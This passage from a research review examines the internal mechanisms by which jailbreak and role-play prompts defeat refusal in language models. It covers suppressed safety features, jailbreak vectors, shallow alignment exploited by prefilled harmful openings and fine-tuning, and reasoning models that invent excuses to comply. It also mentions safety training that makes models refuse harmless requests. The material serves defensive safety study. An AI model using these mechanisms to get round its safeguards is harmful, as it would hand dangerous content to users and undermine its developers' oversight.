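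### Safety features that other features hold down

Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments show where refusal weakens, but not what weakens it. Role-play may activate features that inhibit the ones needed for refusal. Attribution graphs like those for Haiku would not show this inhibition, because they leave out inactive features.

Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, searched for such features in five small Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. For each model, they selected 50 features that were more active on refused requests than on harmless ones. They switched off one feature at a time on refused requests that activated it. For between 78 and 100 per cent of the features, depending on the model, this turned at least one refusal into a harmful answer. Switching off the most influential feature did so for 82.5 per cent of the refusals on which they tested it.

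To study bypass prompts, the researchers had another language model rewrite refused requests, for example as fiction or technical documentation, until the target model answered. They estimated how strongly other features inhibited each safety feature by summing the negative connections from active features, weighted by those features' activity. After the rewriting, inhibition of the safety features that their method ranked highest was typically two to four times as strong, and the activity of these features fell by as much as 80 per cent. In Qwen3-8B, six of the ten features they examined became less active and four became more active.

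Swain and Dutta averaged activity over all the tokens in a prompt, which is a weakness of these measurements. A fictional framing adds text unrelated to the harmful request, so a safety feature's average can fall even if the feature responds to the request as strongly as before. The added text would also activate story features and raise the estimate of inhibition. Comparing only the tokens of the request and the assistant-start tokens would avoid this problem.

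Their next experiment avoids this problem by leaving the prompt unchanged. They multiplied the activity of the inhibiting features by eight on requests that the model had refused. The safety features' activity fell by 42 per cent on average, and the model answered 29 per cent of the requests. When they did the same to random active features, it answered 5 per cent. Inhibition can therefore prevent refusal, although an eightfold increase is larger than the changes they measured under real bypass prompts.

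Weakening the inhibition under a successful bypass prompt, or restoring a single safety feature to its earlier activity, rarely stopped the model from answering. A feature's importance for refusal also did not predict whether a bypass prompt would suppress it. In Gemma-3-4B, the feature whose removal ended the most refusals became 16 per cent more active under successful bypass prompts. Refusal seems to depend on several features at once, so removing one can end it, but restoring one is usually not enough to bring it back. This would also explain why Chowdhury and colleagues' repair worked, since it moved the whole vector.

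### Evidence that bypass prompts hide the harm

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) tested a wider range of prompts in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* and reached a different conclusion. They applied 26 types of bypass prompt to 352 harmful requests. Their main experiments used four models that such prompts often work on: two versions of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B.

For each successful type, the researchers computed a *jailbreak vector*, the average difference in the model's activations between a request with the bypass prompt and the same request without it, measured at the last token of the instruction. The vectors for very different types were similar, with average cosines of 0.49 to 0.66 depending on the model. When the researchers subtracted one type's vector while the model processed prompts of other types, attacks that had all succeeded without the subtraction succeeded at most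 14 per cent of the time on average. When they subtracted a random vector of the same length, 57 to 71 per cent still succeeded.

They then tested whether the shared part was a loss of perceived harm. They computed a harmfulness direction from harmful questions and harmless rewrites of them. The model's vectors at the end of the instruction were less similar to this direction under every successful type of bypass prompt, though the change was much smaller in MPT.

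The researchers also removed the harmfulness direction from the jailbreak vectors and repeated the subtraction. The altered vectors prevented clearly fewer attacks in every model except MPT, where attack success rose only from 5 to 7 per cent. In Vicuna 13B, for example, it rose from 2 to 48 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for a random vector. The harmfulness direction therefore accounted for about 70 per cent of the jailbreak vectors' advantage over a random vector in both Vicuna models and in Llama 2 13B, a more resistant model, and for about 40 to 50 per cent in Qwen1.5 and two newer Llama models.

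The size of the drop in perceived harm did not predict how often a type of prompt succeeded. One role-play prompt worked on about 96 per cent of requests in Qwen1.5, although it reduced perceived harm comparatively little. Ball and colleagues say that a model may recognise the harm in such cases but fail to refuse, and that reducing perceived harm is probably not the only way these prompts succeed.

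Their "harmfulness" direction may also capture a good deal of refusal. They checked it by showing that adding it makes a model refuse harmless questions, but Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that adding either a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction does this. A better check would have been to ask the model whether a request could cause harm, as Zhao's group did.

He, Wang and colleagues (*JailbreakScope*, 2026) also found that bypass prompts make harmful requests look safe internally. They studied seven bypass methods on five models, using probes trained on harmful and safe prompts, and found that bypass prompts moved the models' internal vectors towards the safe side. The prompts also weakened the components that promote refusal and strengthened those that promote agreement, and the two changes were strongly correlated.

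That correlation is partly a result of the method. He and colleagues took the direction that their probe used to separate safe from harmful prompts and found the words that it and its opposite promoted most, such as "Sure" and "Sorry". They judged each component by how much it favoured one word over the other, so both measurements depend on the same direction. If that direction corresponds to "Sure" and "Sorry", it may track the model's coming answer more closely than the harm in the request.

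### One mechanism or many

Ball and colleagues infer that different types of bypass prompt share a mechanism, because a vector from one type works against others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found much less in common. They collected 10,800 bypass attempts using 35 methods, and trained probes to predict from the last token of the prompt whether an attempt would succeed. The probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time in three of the five models, and at least 70 per cent in the other two, on methods they had seen in training. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

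The probes' average accuracy was typically below 70 per cent on methods left out of their training, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was Ministral, which the researchers say had no safety training. They conclude that different methods exploit different features of prompts.

Poor transfer is only moderate evidence for this. The methods' success rates varied widely, so a probe could predict success by learning to recognise the most effective methods. Such a probe would fail on an unfamiliar method even if all the methods worked in the same way. Testing whether probes can predict which requests succeed within a single method would remove this shortcut.

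Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to edit the models. Non-linear probes, which can detect combinations of features that no single direction captures, guided edits that changed the answers more strongly and reliably than those guided by linear probes. When the researchers used non-linear probes to make harmful requests succeed more often, the success rate nearly doubled. At least some of what the probes found therefore influences the answer, and a single direction does not describe all of it.

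Both results can be true if many causes lead to the same final step. Ball and colleagues' vectors act on that step, so a vector that pushes a model towards refusal should stop many kinds of bypass prompt, however each of them works. Kirch and colleagues looked for what the prompts had in common before that step and found little.

*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) explains one successful prompt at a time by comparing it with the plain version of the same request, which the model refuses. The method estimates how much copying each sparse-autoencoder feature from the plain version at each token would move the model's first word towards a refusal. It makes the most promising change, recalculates the estimates, and repeats until the model refuses.

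In a Llama model, six changes were enough on average to restore refusal, while earlier methods often failed after 20. Recalculating after each change matters because one change can alter the effect of the next. Swain and Dutta could not restore refusal with one feature, which fits this result, since most successful prompts seem to require several changes.

The method finds a small set of changes that restores refusal, but these may only compensate for something else that the bypass prompt changed. The method still comes closer to explaining the bypass than general steering does, because every change comes from a real difference between the two prompts.

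### How the findings could fit together

The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Chowdhury and colleagues compared a harmful request with a harmless one inside the same role-play. Ball and colleagues compared a harmful request with and without the bypass prompt. The first comparison can show no drop in recognised harm even when the second shows a large one.

Suppose a model gives each request a harm score and refuses if the score is above 6. Without role-play, a harmful request scores 10 and a harmless one scores 2. A role-play framing lowers both scores by 5, to 5 and −3. The difference is still 8, so retention would be perfect and a probe could separate the two requests as easily as before. But the harmful request now scores below the threshold, so the model answers it. A researcher who measured the difference would report that the model still recognises the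 harm, while one who measured the harmful request's score would report that the prompt hid it.

Results from Vicuna suggest that this happens in practice. Ball and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Vicuna could still tell harmful from harmless instructions under two types of bypass prompt, but in their own experiments they found the largest drop in perceived harm in Vicuna 13B. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra's experiments on languages with little training data gave similar results.

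Where the measurement is taken also matters. Chowdhury and colleagues measured retention at the words of the request, while Ball and colleagues measured at the end of the whole instruction, which in many bypass prompts comes after further text. Information about harm may be strong at the first point and weak at the second. Kumar and Ahuja found a related shift between layers. The changes that restored refusal were mainly at the request's tokens in early layers and almost entirely at punctuation and chat-template tokens in later layers.

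Results also vary by model and prompt. MPT kept most of its harm signal under prompts that reduced it in Vicuna. In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, adding the harm direction in a middle layer had an effect that disappeared before the output, whereas the same kind of steering made the models studied by Zhao, Huang and colleagues refuse. Disguising a word may keep a model from recognising the harm, while role-play leaves the word visible and changes how the model responds to it. *HARC* (2026) describes bypass prompts as suppressing both the harmfulness and refusal directions before the model starts to answer, and proposes training that couples the two signals.

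It is uncertain whether the harm signal at the request is strong enough to trigger refusal under role-play. Chowdhury and colleagues found that 75 to 80 per cent of the difference survived on AdvBench, but the lost part could matter for requests close to the refusal threshold. Kumar and Ahuja's results suggest that it sometimes does, because copying values into the request tokens would change little if those tokens were already intact. However, their prompts included many kinds besides role-play. A direct test would be to restore only the request tokens in role-play prompts to their values in the plain request and check whether refusal returns. Chowdhury and colleagues edited only the assistant-start tokens, where the model's answer may already be determined.

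## Safety training concentrated in the first words of an answer

Safety training seems to act mostly on the beginning of an answer, which is also where role-play prompts weaken refusal. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained models with their base models token by token. They found that the models differed mainly in the first few tokens of their answers, a pattern they call *shallow safety alignment*. A model trained this way may refuse reliably when it starts the answer itself, but little stops it from continuing an answer that already begins by complying.

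### A difference that fades after a few tokens

On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues tested the effect of such an opening alone by making base models start their answers with one. The Llama-2-7B base model normally gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the instructions, but to only 2.1 per cent when its answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. In ordinary text, a passage that starts by declining seldom goes on to help, and base models have learned this pattern. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe by changing only the first words of its answers.

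The researchers tested whether training does this with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) ln(P(v) / Q(v)), summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

P is the safety-trained model's probability distribution for the next token, and Q is the base model's. D is zero if the two are identical. The researchers gave both models the same request and the same beginning of a harmful answer written by another model, then computed D at each position in that answer.

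Suppose that only three tokens are possible. At the first position, the safety-trained model gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, where the first token begins a refusal, and the base model gives them 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. The divergence is

0.90 ln(0.90/0.10) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.60) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.30) ≈ 1.76.

Twenty tokens into the harmful answer, the probabilities might be 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 in one model and 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10 in the other, a divergence of about 0.01. These numbers are invented, but the measured divergence for Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B was also high for the first few tokens and much lower after that.

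The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that opening. If training cuts the probability of the opening from 0.6 to 0.001 but leaves the probability of the rest at 0.9, the probability of a harmful answer falls from 0.54 to 0.0009. The model then looks safe in any test where it writes the whole answer. If something else supplies the opening, the model still completes the harmful answer with probability 0.9.

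Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers was close to zero without any supplied text, but rose to 42.1 per cent when Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer. The rate was 51.5 per cent with ten tokens and 57.0 per cent with 40, not far below the base model's rate without any supplied text. Chance can also produce a compliant opening. When the researchers sampled replies under many randomness settings, 54.9 per cent of the HEx-PHI instructions led to harmful answers.

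The later computation still has some effect, since over 40 per cent of the continuations were not harmful even after 40 tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku also refused after finishing a harmful sentence. The measurements come from two model families from 2023 and 2024, and developers may have trained later models differently.

### Why training changes so little later on

Qi and colleagues attribute this concentration to the training data. People who write example answers do not naturally write one that begins with instructions for a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies. Once it opens nearly all its replies to harmful requests with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful beginning from which it could learn to recover.

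Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on how much a model can learn from each token. In standard training, the push on a token's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, the push is 0.98, while a later word in the refusal might already have a probability of 0.95 and get a push of only 0.05. They prove that training changes the model's predictions of later tokens very little if the base model is already nearly certain of them.

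Real models' next-token predictions are less certain than the theorem requires. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. The theorem also limits the total size of the training updates, which would restrict change at every position. It explains why safety training tends to be shallow, but does not show that it must be. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers another explanation, that early tokens receive a stronger learning signal because they influence all later predictions.

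The 1 − p rule also helps explain why further training can undo refusal so quickly. A safety-trained model gives compliant openings very low probabilities, so training on harmful answers affects those tokens most. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful answers. The share of harmful replies rose from 1.5 to 22.4 per cent after two updates and to 87.9 per cent after six. The model's predictions changed most for the first few tokens.

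They then repeated the training with a penalty for changing the model's predictions, which was much stronger for the first five tokens of an answer than for the rest. The rate of harmful replies was 4.6 per cent, compared with 88.9 per cent after ordinary training. This supports the claim that refusal in this model depends heavily on the first words of its answer.

### Training on answers that recover midway

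If the problem is that models are never trained to recover from a harmful opening, developers can add examples of recovery to the training data. Qi and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the training examples built from these gave only the refusal, while the other half began with up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and then switched abruptly to the refusal. They also included ordinary requests with the model's original answers, to preserve its usefulness.

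The table gives attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat, in per cent.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer begins with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Answer begins with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |

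The divergence from the base model also rose at later tokens, as intended. Performance on ordinary tasks fell slightly, with the model's answers beating those of an older OpenAI model in 49.5 per cent of comparisons, down from 51.8 per cent.

Further refusal training alone does not produce these gains. Lyu and colleagues trained the same model on the same requests with refusals only, and it still gave harmful answers at least 75 per cent of the time when its answer began with harmful text. With recovery examples, the rate was 3.8 per cent after 25 harmful tokens and 20.9 per cent after 100, twice the length used in training.

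Training on recovery from harmful openings also transferred poorly to harmful text partway through a refusal, where the model failed 18 to 34 per cent of the time. Training on interruptions throughout the answer cut the failure rate to 3 to 6 per cent, with little change in how the model handled harmful openings. Depth is evidently not the whole problem, because a model can open with a long refusal and still follow a harmful passage after it.

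After Qi and colleagues' training, optimised suffixes still succeeded on almost a fifth of requests, and further training on harmful data could still remove refusal. In Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Prateek Mittal, one of the researchers, calls deeper safety training necessary but not sufficient. Other training methods also seem able to extend safety deeper into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a staged training schedule and reports that, averaged over three models, its measure of how strongly a model suppresses harmful tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0 for tokens 20 to 100 of an answer.

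Models may also recognise harm deep into an answer without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted assistant-start tokens into harmful answers and found a clear internal signal for harm at those tokens, which grew clearer the further the answer went. The signal was much weaker at the answer's own tokens. This fits a pathway in which information about harm reaches the start of a reply but has no regular route to the later words.

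### Heads that continue and heads that refuse

In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked inside Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the tendency to continue a text. They compared a type of prompt that makes a compliant answer look as if it has already begun with a similar prompt that the models usually refused.

They ranked attention heads by *path patching*, a variant of activation patching that traces the effect of a component's output on later computation. Each head's score is

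D(P_refused ‖ P_bypass) − D(P_refused ‖ P_patched),

where D is the KL divergence between predictions for the next token. If the bypass prompt moves the predictions 2.0 away from those of the refused prompt, and patching one head reduces this to 0.5, the head scores 1.5. The score makes sense only if the researchers copied the head's output from the refused run into the bypass run. Their written description has it the other way round, in which case a head with no effect would get the highest score.

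To test the heads more directly, the researchers switched off each of the ten highest-ranked heads in turn under the bypass prompt. They called a head a *safety head* if switching it off raised attack success and a *continuation head* if switching it off lowered attack success. Then they multiplied the output of three heads of one kind by five. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat, in per cent.

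| Requests | Unchanged | Safety heads amplified | Continuation heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0 | 4.4 | 64.2 |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0 | 16.0 | 63.0 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0 | 16.0 | 92.0 |

Steering the model with both kinds of head at once reduced attack success on JailbreakBench from 26 to 11 per cent in Llama and from 36 to 9 per cent in Qwen. Steering with randomly chosen heads reduced it only to 24 per cent in Llama and 30 per cent in Qwen, so the effect depends on which heads are used.

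Deng and colleagues interpret this as a contest between the habit of continuing text, which comes from pretraining, and refusal, which comes from safety training. If they are right, it is an internal counterpart of the competing objectives that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described. The experiments show that the two sets of heads have opposite effects, but not that the "continuation heads" promote continuation in general, as their name implies. The researchers chose these heads because they promote harmful answers, which they might do by carrying the content of the request or by promoting agreement. A test on ordinary text, such as an unfinished story, would show whether they also promote continuation there. The models wrote at most 32 tokens per reply, too few to show whether they would have recovered later.

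The safety heads seem to work differently in the two models. Deng and colleagues asked the models whether requests were harmful, much as Zhao, Huang and colleagues had, so a model had to answer with an accepting word to identify a request as harmful. Switching off the safety heads in Llama cut the share of harmful requests it identified from 89.0 to 51.5 per cent, and amplifying them fivefold raised it to 96.2 per cent. In Qwen, switching them off did not change the share, while amplifying them lowered it from 97.1 to 44.6 per cent.

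The Qwen result fits heads that simply promote refusing words. The Llama result does not, because amplifying the heads there made the accepting word more common. Llama's safety heads therefore probably help it recognise harm, while Qwen's act at the later step of promoting refusing words. Defences that target such heads would have to find them separately in each model.

### When the answer is a single letter

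A model can also skip the usual opening of a refusal because the required answer format leaves no room for it. Tests of hazardous knowledge commonly use multiple-choice questions and accept only a letter as the answer. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied this with WMDP, a set of 3,668 questions about biological, chemical and computer security. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each question in its original multiple-choice form and in an open-ended form without the options.

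The models refused many of the open-ended questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones. Llama refused open-ended questions far more often than Qwen did. The models chose the right letter about as often for questions they refused in open-ended form as for those they never refused.

The cause was the instruction to reply with only a letter. The researchers tracked the probability that Llama's first word would be "I", which opened 99.5 per cent of its refusals and 1.7 per cent of its other replies. On 154 questions that Llama mostly refused in open-ended form, this probability was about 0.5 when the prompt included the answer options but not the instruction. Adding the instruction anywhere in the prompt reduced it to about 0.05.

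That drop alone does not show that refusal changed internally, since an instruction to answer with one letter makes every other first word less likely. The model's internal vectors for these questions are more informative. Their cosine with the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in open-ended form but below 0.04 in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 of harmless questions. The computation that normally leads to refusal therefore seems to have hardly started in multiple-choice form, although vectors near the end of a prompt also reflect what the model is about to write.

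Evidence that choosing a letter actively blocks refusal is weaker. In Llama, removing the ten heads that most promoted the letters lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised the probability of "I" from under 0.01 to 0.05. Removing random heads from the same layers had neither effect. The effect is specific to those ten heads, but it is small and did not appear in Qwen.

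The behavioural result matters most to people who read hazard tests. A multiple-choice score measures what a model knows, but it is poor evidence of whether the model would give someone the same information if asked in an ordinary conversation. The near absence of refusals on such a test is equally poor evidence that safety training has failed. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting open-ended results alongside the multiple-choice score.

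### Models that talk themselves out of refusing

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. This could make the first words less decisive, because the model can still detect harm and switch to refusing. It could also give the model more chances to generate reasons to comply.

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found the second effect in models that were trained further on harmless reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics and code. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5 per cent of 313 plainly harmful requests. Afterwards, they did so for 60 to 95 per cent. In 20 to 60 per cent of these cases, depending on the model, the chain of thought contained an invented excuse. For example, a model might assume that a person who asked how to steal credit card details was a security professional, although nothing in the request suggested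 this.

A failure to recognise the harm cannot explain this, because the models classified 95 to 99 per cent of the requests as unsafe when asked directly. Most of the chains with an excuse also stated that the request was harmful or illegal.

Yong and Bach made the internal measurements on s1.1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on 1,000 reasoning examples. They computed one direction for compliance and another for perceived harm, and measured how far the model's vectors moved along each during a sentence that made an excuse. For comparison, they returned to the same point and had the model rewrite the sentence until it contained no excuse. They averaged the measurements over 102 cases.

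| Sentence in the chain of thought | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten without one | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The comparison is good because everything before the sentence is identical. It shows that excuses change the model's internal state, but showing that they also change the answer would require comparing the final replies after each version. Adding the perceived-harm direction after an excuse brought back refusals, but such steering can also make models refuse harmless requests.

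Another of their measurements suggests that the excuse is only part of the cause. At the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, the compliance score was strongly positive in s1.1-7B and strongly negative in the original Qwen model, so reasoning training had evidently made the model more inclined to comply from the start.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found a failure at the end of the chain of thought. They trained a probe to predict refusal from a model's vectors and applied it at every token. In poorly protected reasoning models, the predicted refusal score rose during the thinking, then dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that end the thinking and lead into the answer. In better protected models, the score dropped little or not at all. Switching off the 3 per cent of attention heads that most reduced the score brought attack success below 10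 per cent.

The probe's high score during thinking may reflect recognised harm more than an intention to refuse. The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and normal answers to harmless ones, so it could have learned to tell them apart by the subject of the request as easily as by the refusal. If so, the signal for harm is strong but has little effect where the answer begins, as in the role-play result.

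### How much the reasoning decides

In models whose reasoning can be switched off, refusal may depend on the empty space where the reasoning would go. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) identifies attention heads that attend to this space and support refusal when it is empty. Filling it with any text, regardless of content, could weaken refusal.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) suggests that a model's reasoning often has little effect on whether it refuses. In tests on Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, a probe on the first token of the chain of thought predicted whether the model would finally refuse, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. Some requests are easy to judge, so early prediction alone is not surprising, and the researchers also tested whether later reasoning could change the result.

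They cut chains of thought short at various points and had the model answer eight times from each point. They measured uncertainty as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals among the eight answers. This is 1 for an even split and 0 if all the answers agree. After the first 20 per cent of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, about the value for a 95 to 5 split. The outcome was usually settled by then, although a fifth of a long chain can be far more than the few tokens that Qi and colleagues had in mind.

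Ri and colleagues also looked for places where the text switched between favouring refusal and favouring compliance. Between 71 and 92 per cent of these switches had no significant effect on the final answer. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30 per cent of prompts in any model. It made GPT-OSS refuse more requests, including harmless ones, and made the other three models comply with more requests, including harmful ones.

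This need not contradict Yong and Bach's findings. An excuse can appear in the first fifth of the chain, and if a model leans towards compliance before it starts to reason, the excuse it writes may not affect the answer. Ri and colleagues did find some switches that affected the answer, nearly all in the direction the text suggested. All four of their models have 20 billion parameters or fewer, so larger commercial models may use their reasoning more.

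Small amounts of training can restore refusal in reasoning models. After Yong and Bach added 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training of s1.1-7B, the model refused over 95 per cent of harmful requests. About 37 per cent of its safe replies still followed a chain of thought that contained an excuse, so the training had mostly stopped the model from acting on excuses. Yin and colleagues trained two models on the 700 examples in which the refusal score dropped most sharply, which lowered attack success on JailbreakBench from about 32 per cent to between 3 and 5 per cent.

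Such training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Ri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the full set of 1,000 examples from which Yong and Bach had drawn their 50. Harmful answers on a harder set of requests fell from 86.9 to 41.0 per cent, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.0 to 45.5 per cent, so much of the apparent gain in safety came from the model becoming more likely to refuse requests in general.

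*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead trains a model to assess the user's intent and state a decision before it answers. The trained model then differs from the untrained one throughout the assessment, not just in the first few tokens, and differs most near the decision. After that the difference fades, as it did in Qi and colleagues' measurements, so the rest of the answer would still do little to correct a wrong decision.

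## Whether a way around must exist

Developers can train a model against each bypass prompt they discover. According to three arguments, some bypass would remain no matter how long they continued. One argument is informal, and the other two are based on theorems.

In the weakest sense, the conclusion is certainly true. A language model turns its scores into probabilities with a formula that never gives exactly zero. Unless the developers discard the least likely tokens, every possible answer, including harmful ones, therefore has some probability after every prompt. But nobody will ever see an answer whose probability is one in 10¹⁰⁰. The stronger claim, and the one worth testing, is that there is always some prompt that makes a harmful answer likely.

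### Many routes to the same knowledge

In the informal argument, a model's knowledge is stored in a network of *gated circuits*, which are routes through the model's components with gates that open or close depending on the prompt. Safety training closes gates on the routes that its examples activate, but a different wording can reach the same knowledge by a route that is still open. Nobody can list all the routes in advance, so on this view training will always miss one.

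Attempts to edit single facts give this picture some support. If researchers suppress the activations that produce "Paris" in reply to one question, the model may still answer "Paris" when they reword the question, which suggests that the fact is not stored in one place.

A proponent of the argument adds two small fine-tuning demonstrations. The first used a model fine-tuned on a single example, in which a question followed a made-up marker numbered 00 and the answer named the marker and said it was at the start of the sentence. When a marker numbered 99 came at the end of the question instead, the model named marker 99 and said it was inside the sentence. The proponent argues that a new circuit should have produced an unrelated reply to the changed prompt, so training must have adjusted existing routes. In the second, the same model was given the original marker followed by a question about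 the number of planets, and it wrote about the human senses. The version without fine-tuning answered the question correctly. The proponent infers that the marker blocked the route to the fact.

Both inferences go well beyond the evidence. Nobody looked at the model's activations, so the routes and gates are guesses based on its replies. The first result shows that a model can generalise from one example, and the second may show only that training on one odd example damaged the model's answers whenever the marker appeared. Neither demonstration blocks one route to a harmful answer and then finds another.

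A large number of routes through a model does not guarantee a way around its safety pathways. Suppose that information can pass through any of ten components in each of ten layers. That makes ten billion routes, but blocking the ten components of any one layer cuts them all. A defender needs to know the smallest set of points that would block every route, which can't be worked out from the number of routes alone. Every harmful answer has to pass through the last layers and come out as text, so a check at either point would apply whichever route the prompt took. Such a check might fail for other reasons, but the number of routes does not show that it must.

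Redundancy can also help the defender, because when a prompt bypasses one refusal circuit, an overlapping one may still produce a refusal. The proponent also cites the finding that a few harmful training examples can change a model's behaviour broadly as a sign that knowledge is spread out, but it is at least as good a sign that many behaviours share a control, which would help the defender. Finally, no prompt can draw out knowledge that the model never acquired.

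### An attempt to measure rerouting

*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* looked for changes of route inside Llama-2-7B-chat. The researchers paired each of 30 bypass attempts with a harmless prompt and built an attribution graph for both. They defined the strength of a route as the product of the weights of its links, and scored how much the bypass attempt changed it:

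R = |A_bypass − A_harmless| / A_harmless.

A route whose three links have weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 has a strength of 0.1. If the bypass prompt doubles the first weight, the strength becomes 0.2 and R is 1. Each pair's *rerouting score* is the average of R over the 20 strongest routes in the harmless prompt's graph.

The model answered four of the 30 bypass attempts. Success correlated with the rerouting score but not significantly with any of the three other measures, which counted changes in the graph's features. The table shows the main result and the later checks.

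| Test | Pairs | Successes | Correlation of rerouting with success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 6 layers, all attempts | 30 | 4 | 0.46 |
| First 6 layers, only attempts that change topic midway | 10 | 3 | 0.87 |
| First 16 layers, all attempts | 30 | 4 | 0.21 |
| New pairs on unrelated topics | 500 | 42 | None (every score was zero) |

The researchers counted 11 prompts that begin with a harmless topic and drift towards a harmful one, including one they added because their keyword rules had missed it. The four that succeeded scored at least 0.88, and the seven that failed scored at most 0.67. Two of the 11 were about the same harmful subject, but the model answered the one that scored 1.49 and refused the one that scored 0.63, so the subject alone does not explain the difference.

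In the checks on 500 new pairs, the harmless and harmful prompts had so little in common that their graphs shared no routes to compare, so the score was exactly zero each time. The researchers treat this as a limit on where their measure applies, which is fair, but the main result still lacks a larger test.

Extending the analysis from six layers to 16 made the correlation too weak to distinguish from chance. The six-layer and 16-layer scores for the same 30 pairs were also unrelated (correlation −0.06). The researchers attribute this to transcoders that reproduce some middle layers poorly. But they also report that the transcoders captured only 21 per cent of the variation in the fourth layer's output and 44 per cent in the sixth's. Both layers were in the original analysis, so the same explanation would undermine the main result.

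With only four successes, one wrong label could also change the conclusion. The replies were ten tokens long, and one counted as a success begins "As a responsible and ethical AI language". The researchers say that longer versions of this reply go on to give technical content.

They conclude that successful prompts go around the safety features and leave them active. This seems to conflict with the work of Swain and Dutta, who got harmful answers by suppressing such features. Much of the conflict arises because the rerouting study compared bypass prompts with harmless questions, such as one about photosynthesis. A feature that supports refusal should already be inactive on a harmless question, so this comparison cannot show that a bypass prompt suppressed it. The study's suppression measure was zero for 23 of the 30 pairs. The comparison also weakens the rerouting result, because prompts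 that ask for different things should take different routes anyway. Comparing a bypass prompt with the plain version of the same request would be more informative.

The researchers also tried to undo the four successes by removing the three features that had become most active in each, but refusal did not return in any of them. The removed features accounted for only about 15 per cent of the newly emerged activity, so most of the original route was probably still there. Proponents of gated circuits could therefore cite this result only as weak evidence that other routes took over.

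### A long enough prompt

A more rigorous argument treats the model as a blend of a well-behaved writer and a badly behaved one. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the probability of any text as

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ describes the badly behaved component, P₊ the well-behaved one, and α the weight of the bad component before any prompt. Safety training makes α small. A prompt s then changes the weights, because it is evidence about which of the two is writing. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the bad component after the prompt are

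(α / (1 − α)) × (P₋(s) / P₊(s)).

Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence of the prompt is ten times as likely to come from the bad component as from the good one. Six such sentences bring the odds to even, and eight bring the weight of the bad component to 99 per cent. If training makes the behaviour a million times rarer, reducing α to one in a trillion, the attacker needs six more sentences to reach each level, or 12 and 14 in total.

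The theorem makes this general. Let every sentence have a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good), and let γ, a negative number, be the highest average score that the bad component has after any prompt. Some prompt then brings the model's expected score for its next sentence below γ + ε, and that prompt needs no more than

(1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences. Here β is a lower bound on how strongly each sentence distinguishes the two components, measured as the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In the example, β is ln 10, or about 2.3. With ε at 0.01 the formula gives 8.6 sentences.

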